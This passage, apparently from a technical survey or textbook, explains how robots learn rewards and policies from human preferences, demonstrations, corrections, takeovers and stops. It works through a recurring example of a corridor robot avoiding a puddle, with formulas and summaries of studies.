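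Some robot "preferences" involve no new human judgement. To train *Robometer*, a general reward model for robot arms, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made pairs automatically from a collection of over a million recordings. An expert's recording is ranked above a failed attempt, and a video played forwards is ranked above one that is partly rewound. The model learns from the rewound videos that undoing work is bad, which is what a robot that keeps folding and dropping a towel needs to learn. But pairs like these can only express success and failure, so the corridor robot couldn't learn from them that its owner dislikes wet floors.

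### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the reward collected within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip leaves the agent. They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

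regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return still available from a given position.

Suppose two clips begin at the start of the corridor, with the puddle on the first tile ahead. In one, the robot goes through the puddle to the tile beyond. In the other, it steps sideways and then back to the start. The best return from the start is −6.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return from where it ends | Regret |
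|---|---|---|---|
| Splashes through | −5 | −2 | 1 |
| Steps aside and back | −2 | −6 | 2 |

The second clip's summed reward is higher by 3, so with β = 1 the summed-reward model predicts that the person would choose the splash only 5% of the time. The splash's regret is lower by 1, so the regret model predicts they would choose it 73% of the time. The regret model's prediction seems closer to what people would do, since the robot that splashed is halfway to the doors and the other has achieved nothing. The two models agree on the complete routes A, B and C because all three begin at the same place and end at the doors.

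Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van on a grid after learning the rules and the dollar value of each event. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted them well, since a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%. When there were few answers, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often, but with enough answers both models led to it.

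The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar task. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that considers what the last step leads to but assumes less knowledge. The regret model also assumes that people judge decisions and ignore luck. Someone who sees an agent buy a winning lottery ticket might approve of the result or disapprove of the purchase, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training or the wording of the question could influence which they do.

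Mistaking how people judge may do less harm than it seems. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) explains that if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learned "reward" is approximately the advantage of each action, and maximising it still leads to the same best policy. But advantages, like TAMER's ratings of single moves, are a poor guide once the puddle moves. The same paper instead uses contrastive preference learning, which assumes people judge by regret and trains the policy directly on their choices, without a reward model.

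### Near-ties and the strength of a preference

If the penalty for a wet tile were exactly 2, routes A and B would tie. A person forced to choose would be guessing, and the learner would need many answers to detect the tie. A single honest answer of "about equal" would put the penalty near 2, which is more precise than "B is better". Seneviratne and colleagues dropped the comparisons that their annotators marked "no preference", which gives a cleaner set of choices but discards that information.

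A slider lets people show how strong a preference is. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) assumes that people move it in proportion to the difference in return, up to a difference at which they push it all the way. If someone pushes the slider fully towards B when comparing B with C (a difference of 4) and a quarter of the way towards B when comparing B with A, the difference between B and A is 1, which means a wet tile lowers the return by 3. A plain choice of B over A would only have shown that a wet tile lowers it by more than 2.

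Wilde and colleagues prove that, with error-free answers, the worst-case estimate from a slider is always at least as good as the one from a choice. The slider also did better in their two user studies. But it shares some of the problems of ratings. Someone else might push it all the way at a difference of 2, so the learner has to estimate how each person uses the slider as well as the reward. People may also use only a few points on the slider, as they did in the dog-training experiment.

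Response times can also show how strong a preference is without asking the person for anything more. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on a psychological theory in which people gather evidence until one option is far enough ahead. They reach that point sooner when the difference is large, so a person should choose B over C faster than B over A. Response times also depend on how fast someone reads and how complicated the clips are. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person, and use only their order. In tests with simulated response times, their method needed 61–83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to predict choices or preference strengths equally well. Their language-model test used agreement between annotators as the sign of strength, so the evidence for using real people's response times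 comes from other work.

### When people disagree

Suppose half the annotators give a wet tile a penalty of 3, and the other half, who wear boots, give it a penalty of 1. The first group prefers route B by 1, and the second prefers route A by 1. Their pooled choices split evenly, so the learner concludes that the penalty is 2 and the routes are equally good, though no annotator believes either. Annotators who all thought the routes were equal would produce the same even split.

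Rankings can help separate these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone can't identify the groups in a mixed population, and that rankings of at least three options are necessary. A ranking shows which preferences the same person holds. The usual model treats it as a series of choices, where the person picks the best of all the routes and then the best of those left. With β = 1, the probability of ranking the routes B, A, C is 0.72 × 0.95, or about 0.69.

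Another remedy is to make the reward model predict the spread of rewards as well as their average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with data in which several people judged the same pair. The spread shows where people disagree, but someone still has to decide whose preference the agent should follow.

Even one person's preferences may not fit the model. If they prefer A to B for speed, B to C for safety and C to A for comfort, no set of returns can reproduce all three choices. They may also have no settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never considered, or chose one option but gave the other a higher score. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict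 on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure shows how much the result depends on who answers, but it does not show that the remaining annotators were right. It also comes from judgements of harm, where people are more likely to be unsure. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and worse replies probably reflect stable preferences. Asking the same question twice, or swapping the order of the options, would help developers tell stable preferences from unstable ones.

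### Choosing which question to ask

Some comparisons give the agent no new information. If the corridor robot has been given the cost of a step but not of a wet tile, asking about B and C is pointless because both are dry, but asking about A and B is useful. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a wet tile costing 1 or 3. With β = 1, the answer about A and B provides on average about 0.16 bits of the one bit needed to determine which cost is right. Many methods choose the pair with the highest expected information.

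Christiano and colleagues used a rougher method, training three reward models and asking about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose informative questions in batches, so that several people can answer at once, and prove guarantees about how well the agent learns.

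*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with a robot that has already learned something misleading. Suppose someone has driven the corridor robot across several times, keeping the routes short but paying no attention to the water. The robot may conclude that water doesn't matter, and then have to use its first few questions to correct that belief. The method starts with a diagnosis of which features the person handled carefully and which they neglected. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, such as the number of steps, and discards what it learned about neglected features such as water. It also assumes that features a language model considers irrelevant have little effect on the reward. The usual search for informative questions then leads it to ask about water.

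The robot also explains what it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on that. (People can attach explanations to their own choices too, which is a different kind of feedback.)

In simulation, discarding the misleading beliefs improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13% over the standard method after five questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%. When the robot was unsure about only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but the results later got worse because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others.

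Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to help a simulated robot arm learn to carry coffee past a laptop and a person. Each participant tried all four combinations of standard or corrected beliefs, with or without explanations, and answered ten questions per task. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped the robot learn what it should do, and the combination worked best. Explanations also lowered the participants' reported workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100, but participants didn't clearly prefer having them, and one was unsure how much weight to give the named feature. The researchers told the robot which features the earlier teaching had neglected, so the study didn't test whether it could work out what to ask about.

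They compared these workload scores with those of another 12 people, who had corrected a robot by physically moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Excluding physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so choosing between two clips took less physical effort but was not clearly easier mentally.

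## Demonstrations for the agent to imitate

A person can drive the robot along route B to teach it a route it has never tried, which ratings and comparisons of its own attempts can't do. People demonstrate by remote control, by moving a robot's arm by hand, or by doing the task with a handheld gripper that records its own motion. Each demonstration becomes a list of states, each paired with the action the person took there.

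### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning treats these pairs as a supervised learning problem, in which the policy must predict the person's action from the state. When the actions come from a fixed set, such as steps between tiles, the learner usually minimises

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log π(a | s)

where N is the number of recorded pairs and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the person's action. This is the same log loss that fits a reward model to preferences, with the person's action in place of their choice. The robot needs no reward function and no practice, which is much of the method's appeal.

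For continuous actions such as steering angles, a simple learner minimises the squared difference between its action and the person's. This can produce an action that nobody demonstrated. If one person steers left around a puddle and another steers right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which goes straight through the water. A policy that learns a probability distribution over actions can give high probability to both left and right.

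### How small errors grow

The recordings cover only the states that the person reached. A person driving along route B never reaches the wet tile, so the recordings don't show how to leave it. If the cloned policy slips onto that tile, its next move is unreliable and may lead to a state even less like those in the recordings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the extra cost of an imitating policy compared with the person it imitates. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the person visits, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance that the policy has made a mistake by step t is at most tε. In the worst case it never recovers, and every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1. Summing tε over the T steps gives εT(T + 1)/2, so the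 extra cost is at most εT².

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of lost steps is:

| Length of task | Robot never recovers | Each mistake costs 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 steps | 18.8 | 1 |
| 400 steps | 70.5 | 2 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss if the robot never recovers from a mistake, but only doubles it if the robot always recovers.

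This worst case may be too pessimistic for tasks with a fixed set of actions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse cloning with the log loss above and bound the error over a whole trajectory instead of adding it up step by step. They prove that, for a given number of demonstrations, the extra cost need only grow in proportion to T. The proof requires that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, that one policy is used at every step, and that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. A person who goes left of the puddle on some days and right on others breaks the first condition, and for such demonstrators the quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

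Imitation is harder for robots with continuous actions, because a learner can't match a steering angle exactly the way it can pick the right tile. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. For such policies, no training method that uses only the demonstrations avoids this. In their simulations, errors grew less with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action by repeated refinement, and less still when the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time. They also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states.

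### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' own remedy was to ask the person about the states that the learner actually reaches. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The person demonstrates the task, and the learner clones a first policy.
2. The robot runs its current policy, and the system records the states it reaches.
3. The person labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
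4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and goes back to step 2.

After several rounds, the developers keep the policy that performs best in validation. In the corridor, the person could label the wet tile "step forward" after the robot first slipped onto it, and the robot would then be able to get out by following the next policy.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in states that the learner visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The right-hand column of the table corresponds to u = 5. But if the robot could fall down a staircase at the end of the corridor, u might be as large as T, and the guarantee would be no better than the one for cloning.

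Ross and colleagues tested this in the game Super Tux Kart, with a person steering a kart around a track that floats in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

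DAgger's rounds also add data, so a fair test has to hold the number of labels constant. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated arm that pushes objects aside to reach a target. With 26,373 labels in each case, the arm succeeded 87.8% of the time when some labels were for states it had reached itself, compared with 66.7% when all of them came from the expert's runs. The expert was a program that could see every object and label thousands of states, which would tire a human.

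People find the job harder. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that when control keeps switching between the person and the policy, the robot oscillates and the person struggles to give useful input. Some DAgger variants request input only when the policy is uncertain. Others let the person decide when to take over, which turns labelling into a kind of intervention.

### Working out what the person wanted

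Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstration, then looks for a policy that earns a high return under it. To do this, the learner needs a model of how people choose what to demonstrate. Most methods use the Boltzmann model, named after a formula in physics:

P(trajectory) = exp(β × R(trajectory)) / Σ exp(β × R(any possible trajectory))

This extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to all of them. If A, B and C are the only routes and β = 1, the model predicts that the person will demonstrate B 72% of the time, A 27% and C 1%.

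The learner adjusts the reward until the model makes the actual demonstrations likely. Suppose the penalty for each step is known to be 1, and the learner initially sets the penalty for a wet tile to 1 as well. The model then predicts that the person will walk through the water on 73% of crossings. The demonstrations of route B contain no wet tiles, so the learner raises the wet-tile penalty.

A demonstration of B therefore implies that B beats every alternative, including routes the robot hasn't been shown, whereas a single comparison of B with A covers only those two. But the demonstration doesn't rank the alternatives against each other. Like a preference for B over A, it suggests only that the penalty for a wet tile is more than 2. The short wet route, A, is better than the long dry one, C, only if that penalty is less than 6. If B is blocked, the demonstration doesn't show which of the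 other routes the robot should take.

Repeating the same demonstration won't determine the penalty. The probability of B is 72% at a penalty of 3, 94% at 5 and 98% at 10, so if every demonstration shows B, the estimate rises until it reaches a limit set by the designer. A demonstration in a different place would help more. If the same person walks through a puddle when the dry route would take five extra steps, the penalty is probably below 5.

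Like other reward models, the inferred reward still applies when the puddle moves. It can also lead to better behaviour than the person showed. Suppose the person takes B on 73 of 100 crossings and carelessly takes A on the other 27. A cloned policy copies this mixture and averages a return of −6.27. Fitting the Boltzmann model to the same record gives a penalty of about 3 and treats the A crossings as random slips, so the robot always takes B and gets −6.

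The sum in the formula runs over every possible trajectory, so in a realistic task the learner can only estimate it from samples. The robot also still needs planning or practice to turn the reward into behaviour. The model assumes, too, that worse choices are less likely. Someone who has never noticed route B and always takes C badly violates that assumption, because no penalty for water makes C better than B. The learner must conclude that this person either likes long walks or chooses almost at random.

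### Careless and inconsistent demonstrators

Some tasks are too hard for anyone to demonstrate. The researchers who taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips could recognise a good flip, but they would have had trouble steering the robot through one. More often, people can do the task but not consistently well, so a large collection of recordings mixes good demonstrations with bad ones.

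Developers can discard poor recordings or tell the learner which ones are poor. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose robot model that takes the second approach. Annotators score each recording from 1 to 5 for quality and mark the stretches that contain mistakes, and the system adds the recording's length. During training, the policy receives these labels along with the instruction and learns to predict the actions. After training, an operator can ask for fast, top-quality work without mistakes. The robot can therefore learn something about how objects move from clumsy recordings without copying their flaws.

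A single score won't help when a person handles one part of a task well and neglects another. Someone who carries a mug across a table has to keep it upright, low, and away from both people and electronics. If the distance to a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next, perhaps the laptop doesn't matter to them, or perhaps they were busy watching the coffee. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature its own β:

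P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the total amount of feature i in the trajectory and θᵢ is its weight in the reward. If βᵢ is zero, the weight has no effect on what the person does, so it can't be inferred from the demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them, names one, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. The learner then uses the new demonstrations for that feature and the old ones for the rest.

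Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand while it held a mug. Each person heard all four goals beforehand, then gave six demonstrations for each of three versions of the request. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations that neglected one feature, and measured how much the learned reward improved at picking out good motions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

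| Condition | What the robot did before the demonstration | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Only asked for a demonstration | −0.018 |
| Rollout | Performed the motion that its current reward favoured | −0.016 |
| Explanation | Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Only the explanation helped, but it probably didn't lead people to give better demonstrations. When the researchers ignored what they had asked people to concentrate on and weighted all the demonstrations equally, the score in the explanation condition fell to −0.017. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from giving the learner information about what the person was attending to.

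The demonstrations did change. People who heard an explanation paid less attention to the other goals. Their average distance from the named object hardly changed, but individual distances varied much more. Some took "uncertain about the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. After watching a rollout, people often misjudged which feature was the problem. Five people preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two no guidance. As in their study of comparisons, the researchers supplied the neglected feature, so they didn't test the robot's own diagnosis.

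### Copying the wrong cue

A learner can predict a demonstrator's actions very accurately from something that didn't cause them. If a mop bucket stood beside the puddle in every demonstration, the robot may learn to swerve around buckets instead of puddles. It would then walk into a puddle that had no bucket beside it.

The robot's own actions can create such misleading cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose camera films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an almost perfect sign of braking, so the learner brakes when the light is on. When the learner drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The same training method produces a good driver if the camera can't see the dashboard.

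Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations won't expose this problem, because the cue works there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one policy received the car's recent path and another didn't. The policy that received the path predicted held-out human driving better, but it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. In a common form of the problem, the policy repeats its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. It is a difficulty for any robot that has to remember a sign, because the past observations it needs also reveal its last action.

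DAgger can remove a false link, since the person will label "brake" in states where the light is off, but that may take many labels. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then ask an expert about the states where the subsets disagree most, or let the robot try the subsets and keep the one that earns the highest return. Their method needed far fewer questions than DAgger. Inferring a reward does not automatically prevent false links. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models trained on preferences picked up false cues even from many comparisons.

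### Imitation at large scale

Controlling a robot remotely is slow and ties up expensive hardware, so laboratories want demonstrations that need no robot. Video of people is the most plentiful kind, but it has no action labels. A film of someone walking route B shows the path but not how the robot should move its wheels. A network can learn from video to recognise objects and how they change, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that using what it learns for control still takes robot data or some other link to the robot's actions. Ai and colleagues use human video to help train a separate model that draws what the scene should look like a moment later, and the policy then produces the movements that lead there.

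Handheld grippers with cameras record the motion as well as the picture. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, reports training on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings, followed by about 10,000 hours of further training, mostly on data from real robots. The researchers tested the effect of the gripper recordings on four household tasks, such as packing a bag, in rooms and with objects that the robot had not seen. Without the recordings, the robot succeeded 26% of the time. About 2,500 hours of them raised this to 53%, and 20,000 hours to 75%, with no sign of levelling off.

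New combinations of skills remain difficult. On a simulated kitchen benchmark, the model completed 80.2% of single-skill tasks but only 32.1% of longer tasks that it had not been trained on. The best earlier result on the longer tasks was 14.9%. On another benchmark, the model completed 6.6% of the tasks that required memory, because it received no past observations.

π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, still learns mainly by predicting recorded actions, but many of its recordings come from robots, including earlier models that had improved through reinforcement learning. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement, the model folds T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. It succeeded as often as expert operators did on their first attempts with those arms, and these operators had an average of 375 hours' experience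 of remote control.

When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed only part of the task, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the researchers used the spoken instructions to train a higher-level policy, which then directed the robot through the task without new demonstrations.

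## Corrections, interventions and stops

A person watching a robot work can immediately change what it does. If the corridor robot heads for the puddle, they can press a key for "further left", push it sideways, take the controls and drive it round, or hit the stop button. All four signals concern a state the robot reached by itself, and ordinary demonstrations may never cover that state.

| Signal | What the person gives | What the learner usually makes of it |
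|---|---|---|
| Nudge | A direction: more or less of an action | A slightly altered action to imitate |
| Push | A force on the robot's body | A better path, and from it new reward weights |
| Takeover | A stretch of steering | States and actions to imitate |
| Stop | Only the moment of stopping | Evidence against what the robot had just been doing |

### Nudges

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar named their method for learning from nudges COACH, for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. A plus means that the robot should increase the action, whereas in the unrelated COACH of MacGlashan and colleagues it means that the action was good.

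The method is for continuous actions, such as a speed or a steering angle. For each one, the person gives a signal h, which is +1 for more, −1 for less and 0 for no advice. They don't say how much more, so the designer fixes an error size e in advance. The learner adds this to the action a that the robot took:

label = a + h × e

It then changes the policy to reduce the squared difference between its action and the label. If the policy is a weighted sum of features f, each weight changes by step size × h × e × f. If the robot is steering 10° to the left, e is 5° and the person presses "more", the label is 15°. If the robot needs to steer 30° to miss the puddle, the person will have to press several times.

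Near the correct angle, a fixed e is too large, and the person ends up alternating between "more" and "less". The original COACH therefore trains a second model to predict the advice in each state and uses the magnitude of the prediction as the step size. In states where the advice has alternated, the prediction is near zero, so the policy changes very little.

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, gave COACH a neural network and a store of past nudges to train on again. An experienced teacher spent about 75 minutes nudging a simulated racing car whose only input was raw images. The resulting policy averaged 903 points, on a task that counts as solved at 900. Only one of the five reinforcement learning results they listed for comparison was higher, at 906. Human teachers did better when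 one key changed several controls at once, so that "left" also eased off the accelerator. With a simulated teacher, an agent that reused stored nudges learned more from advice with 20% mistakes than an agent without the store learned from perfect advice.

But old nudges go out of date. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) points out that methods of this kind treat the nudged action as the best one, when the person only indicated that 15° was better than 10°. Once the robot has learned to steer 25°, training again on the old label moves it back towards 15°. Designers often have to keep only recent nudges, which loses some of the benefit of storing them.

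### Pushes

A robot arm built to work near people usually gives way when someone pushes it, then returns to its planned path when they let go. If it was carrying a cup too high, it goes back to carrying it too high. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function. At every time step during the push, their method does three things:

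1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the force. Neighbouring points move too, so a push at one moment becomes a smooth detour.
2. It assumes that the person likes the bent path better than the planned one, and shifts the reward weights to match.
3. It plans the rest of the task again with the new weights.

The second step uses this rule:

new θ = θ + α × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

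Here θ is the list of reward weights, Φ is the total amount of each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the change. The rule follows, after some approximation, from a Boltzmann model of a person who pushes towards paths with a higher return but prefers not to push hard. A prior keeps the weights close to their initial values.

Suppose the corridor robot gives each step and each wet tile a weight of −1, so it plans route A. A push turns A into B, which has two more steps and one fewer wet tile. With α = 0.5, the weight for water falls to −1.5, as it should. But the weight for steps rises from −1 to 0, because the path the person wanted was longer. The robot now avoids the puddle, but it ignores distance and so rates C as highly as B.

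Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. Real robot arms are prone to it because they have many joints, and someone pushing a cup down towards the table may easily tilt it as well. Their method infers which single feature the person most likely meant to change and updates only that feature's weight. In the corridor, if the robot picks water, three updates bring the weight for water to −2.5, B ranks above A, and the weight for steps stays correct. If the robot picks steps, the whole correction is applied to the wrong weight.

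Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a robot arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. When the arm learned from pushes, people pushed less hard and for less time than with an arm that sprang back, and the motion ended up closer to the intended one. Their rating of how well the robot had understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't find it any more predictable. The test was fairly easy because the participants all had technical backgrounds and the robot's reward had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting.

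The problem is worse when the robot's list of features is incomplete. If its reward covers only steps and water, and someone pushes it away from a sleeping cat, it will still change the weight for steps or water. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) argues that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the usual methods compare the available explanations without checking whether any of them is right.

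A push can also train a reward model through comparisons. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) ranks the corrected stretch of motion above the robot's original one and above slightly altered versions of the correction. The first ranking is hard to dispute, but the second makes the strong assumption that the person's correction was better than anything close to it.

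### Takeovers

In a takeover, the person steers for a while and then hands back control. Most current systems are based on DAgger, in which a person labels the states that the learner reaches. In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot and decides when to take over. The learner then learns to imitate the person's actions along with the earlier demonstrations. The person drives continuously and sees the effect of each action, unlike someone labelling recorded states one by one.

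*DeMaVLA* (2026) uses this scheme for a robot that folds clothes. The operator steps in when the robot reaches an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, and guides it back to a state from which it can continue. The new data therefore come mostly from situations the policy handles badly.

Switching control to a person causes its own problems, because operators hesitate or jerk the controls as they take over. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which pools experience from 96 robots, keeps each successful run in full but takes its training targets only from short sequences in which a person supplied every action. This is meant to filter out the awkward moments around the switch. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) tries to make the switch smoother. The system stores the robot's last five seconds, and the operator picks a point in them before taking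 over. The system then blends the commands to the robot's hand from the old position to the operator's over two seconds, but records the operator's commands rather than the blended ones.

All this still requires someone to watch, unless the robot asks for help. If it asks too early, the person demonstrates things it could already do, and if it asks too late, they have to undo damage. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) adjusts the threshold for asking based on what the expert did in earlier takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person only as a backup.

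Some earlier systems reviewed in *UniIntervene++* use takeovers for more than cloning. Sirius also treats a takeover as a sign of how much the person trusted the robot, and weights the recorded data accordingly. HIL-SERL stores the person's actions with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and uses both sets of data for reinforcement learning.

When people take over, though, they are often recovering from a bad situation rather than showing how they would have done the task. Suppose the corridor robot is already standing in the puddle, and the person backs it out and drives it round. If the learner treats the whole crossing as a demonstration of the ideal route, it will infer that the person doesn't much mind water and likes the robot to reverse. It is safer to infer only that, once the robot was in the puddle, the person preferred backing it out to whatever it was about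 to do.

### Stops

Some methods give the robot the same penalty for every intervention. Bıyık objects in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that this discards what the person was trying to achieve and how they corrected the robot. A bare stop includes no recovery or correction to learn from, but its timing still carries some information.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use a hazard model, the kind of model that statisticians use for how long something lasts before it fails. At each step, the chance that the person stops the robot depends on how badly it has done so far:

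hazard at step τ = 1 − exp(−λ × Σ ρ^(τ−t) × Δₜ)

Δₜ is the regret of the action at step t, meaning how far it fell short of the best available action. The sum runs over all steps up to τ. λ is larger for a stricter supervisor, and ρ sets how quickly old mistakes lose their influence, which happens almost at once when ρ is near 0 and never when ρ is 1.

On route A, the robot's only mistake is its first step, into the puddle, which has a regret of 1. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the model predicts:

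| Step | Faded total of mistakes | Chance of a stop, if none so far | Chance that the stop comes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The chance that the person never stops the robot is also 0.39, so an uninterrupted crossing is only weak evidence that the robot did well. If the penalty for a wet tile were 30, the same first step would lose 28 and the person would almost certainly stop the robot at once. An immediate stop is therefore evidence that the penalty for water is high.

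In a simulated grid world, though, Baur and colleagues found that stops ruled out bad regions well but gave little guidance about good ones. A program generated all the stops from the same kind of model, so the experiments don't show whether people stop robots this way. The model also assumes that the supervisor knows the best action in every state, as the regret model of preferences does. A supervisor who misjudges which tiles are wet may fail to stop the robot in time, or may stop it needlessly because a dry tile looks shiny.

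### When people step in, and when they don't

If stepping in means that something is wrong, then doing nothing might mean that all is well. Bıyık describes a method called MILE that makes use of both. In simplified form, its probability of a takeover is

P(takeover) = F(Q(person's action) − Q(robot's expected action) − c)

where Q is the return that an action can lead to, c is the cost of intervening, and F is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. When the robot is about to step into the puddle, the difference in return is 1. If intervening costs the person 0.5, they take over with probability 0.69. If it costs them 2, perhaps because they would have to get up, the probability is 0.16 and their silence means very little.

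The formula depends on what the person expects the robot to do, which MILE also has to learn. Someone who expects the robot to swerve won't intervene even as it heads for the water. And, as with TAMER's trainers, a person who doesn't intervene may just not be watching.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people's expectations affect when they intervene. Each of the 60 participants supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole, and corrected it by hand. The researchers set the robot to succeed on 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. They also varied the arm's motion, which could be predictable (short and direct), legible (exaggerated, to make the target obvious early) or illegible (heading first towards the wrong places). Participants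 believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and so to correct it later and miss more of its failures. The reverse happened.

| | Robot set to succeed 25% of the time | Robot set to succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Path left at the correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
| Path left at the correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
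| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people judge a good robot more strictly than a poor one. Tiredness might also explain part of the difference, since people had three times as many failures to catch with the poor robot. Legible motion did not clearly affect how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correcting. People who put in more effort made somewhat more precise corrections, but this link was weak, and for a poor robot it was weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion.

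Missed corrections matter most to a learner that treats silence as approval. The rates in the table imply that about a quarter of the attempts people didn't correct were failures with the poor robot, compared with about 1% with the good robot, so silence is a much better sign of success when the robot is good. Wang and colleagues report 4% for the poor robot and 7% for the good one, and advise treating silence as less reliable when the robot is good, but those figures don't fit their own rates of missed corrections.

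In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied what happened just before and after people stepped in. They turned each of 876 corrections from the same experiment into pairs of better and worse behaviour. (They report 120 participants, though the original study reports 60.) One set of pairs comes from the content of the correction, where the path the person chose counts as better than the path the robot would have followed. The learner can compare the two paths as wholes or at 30 matched points.

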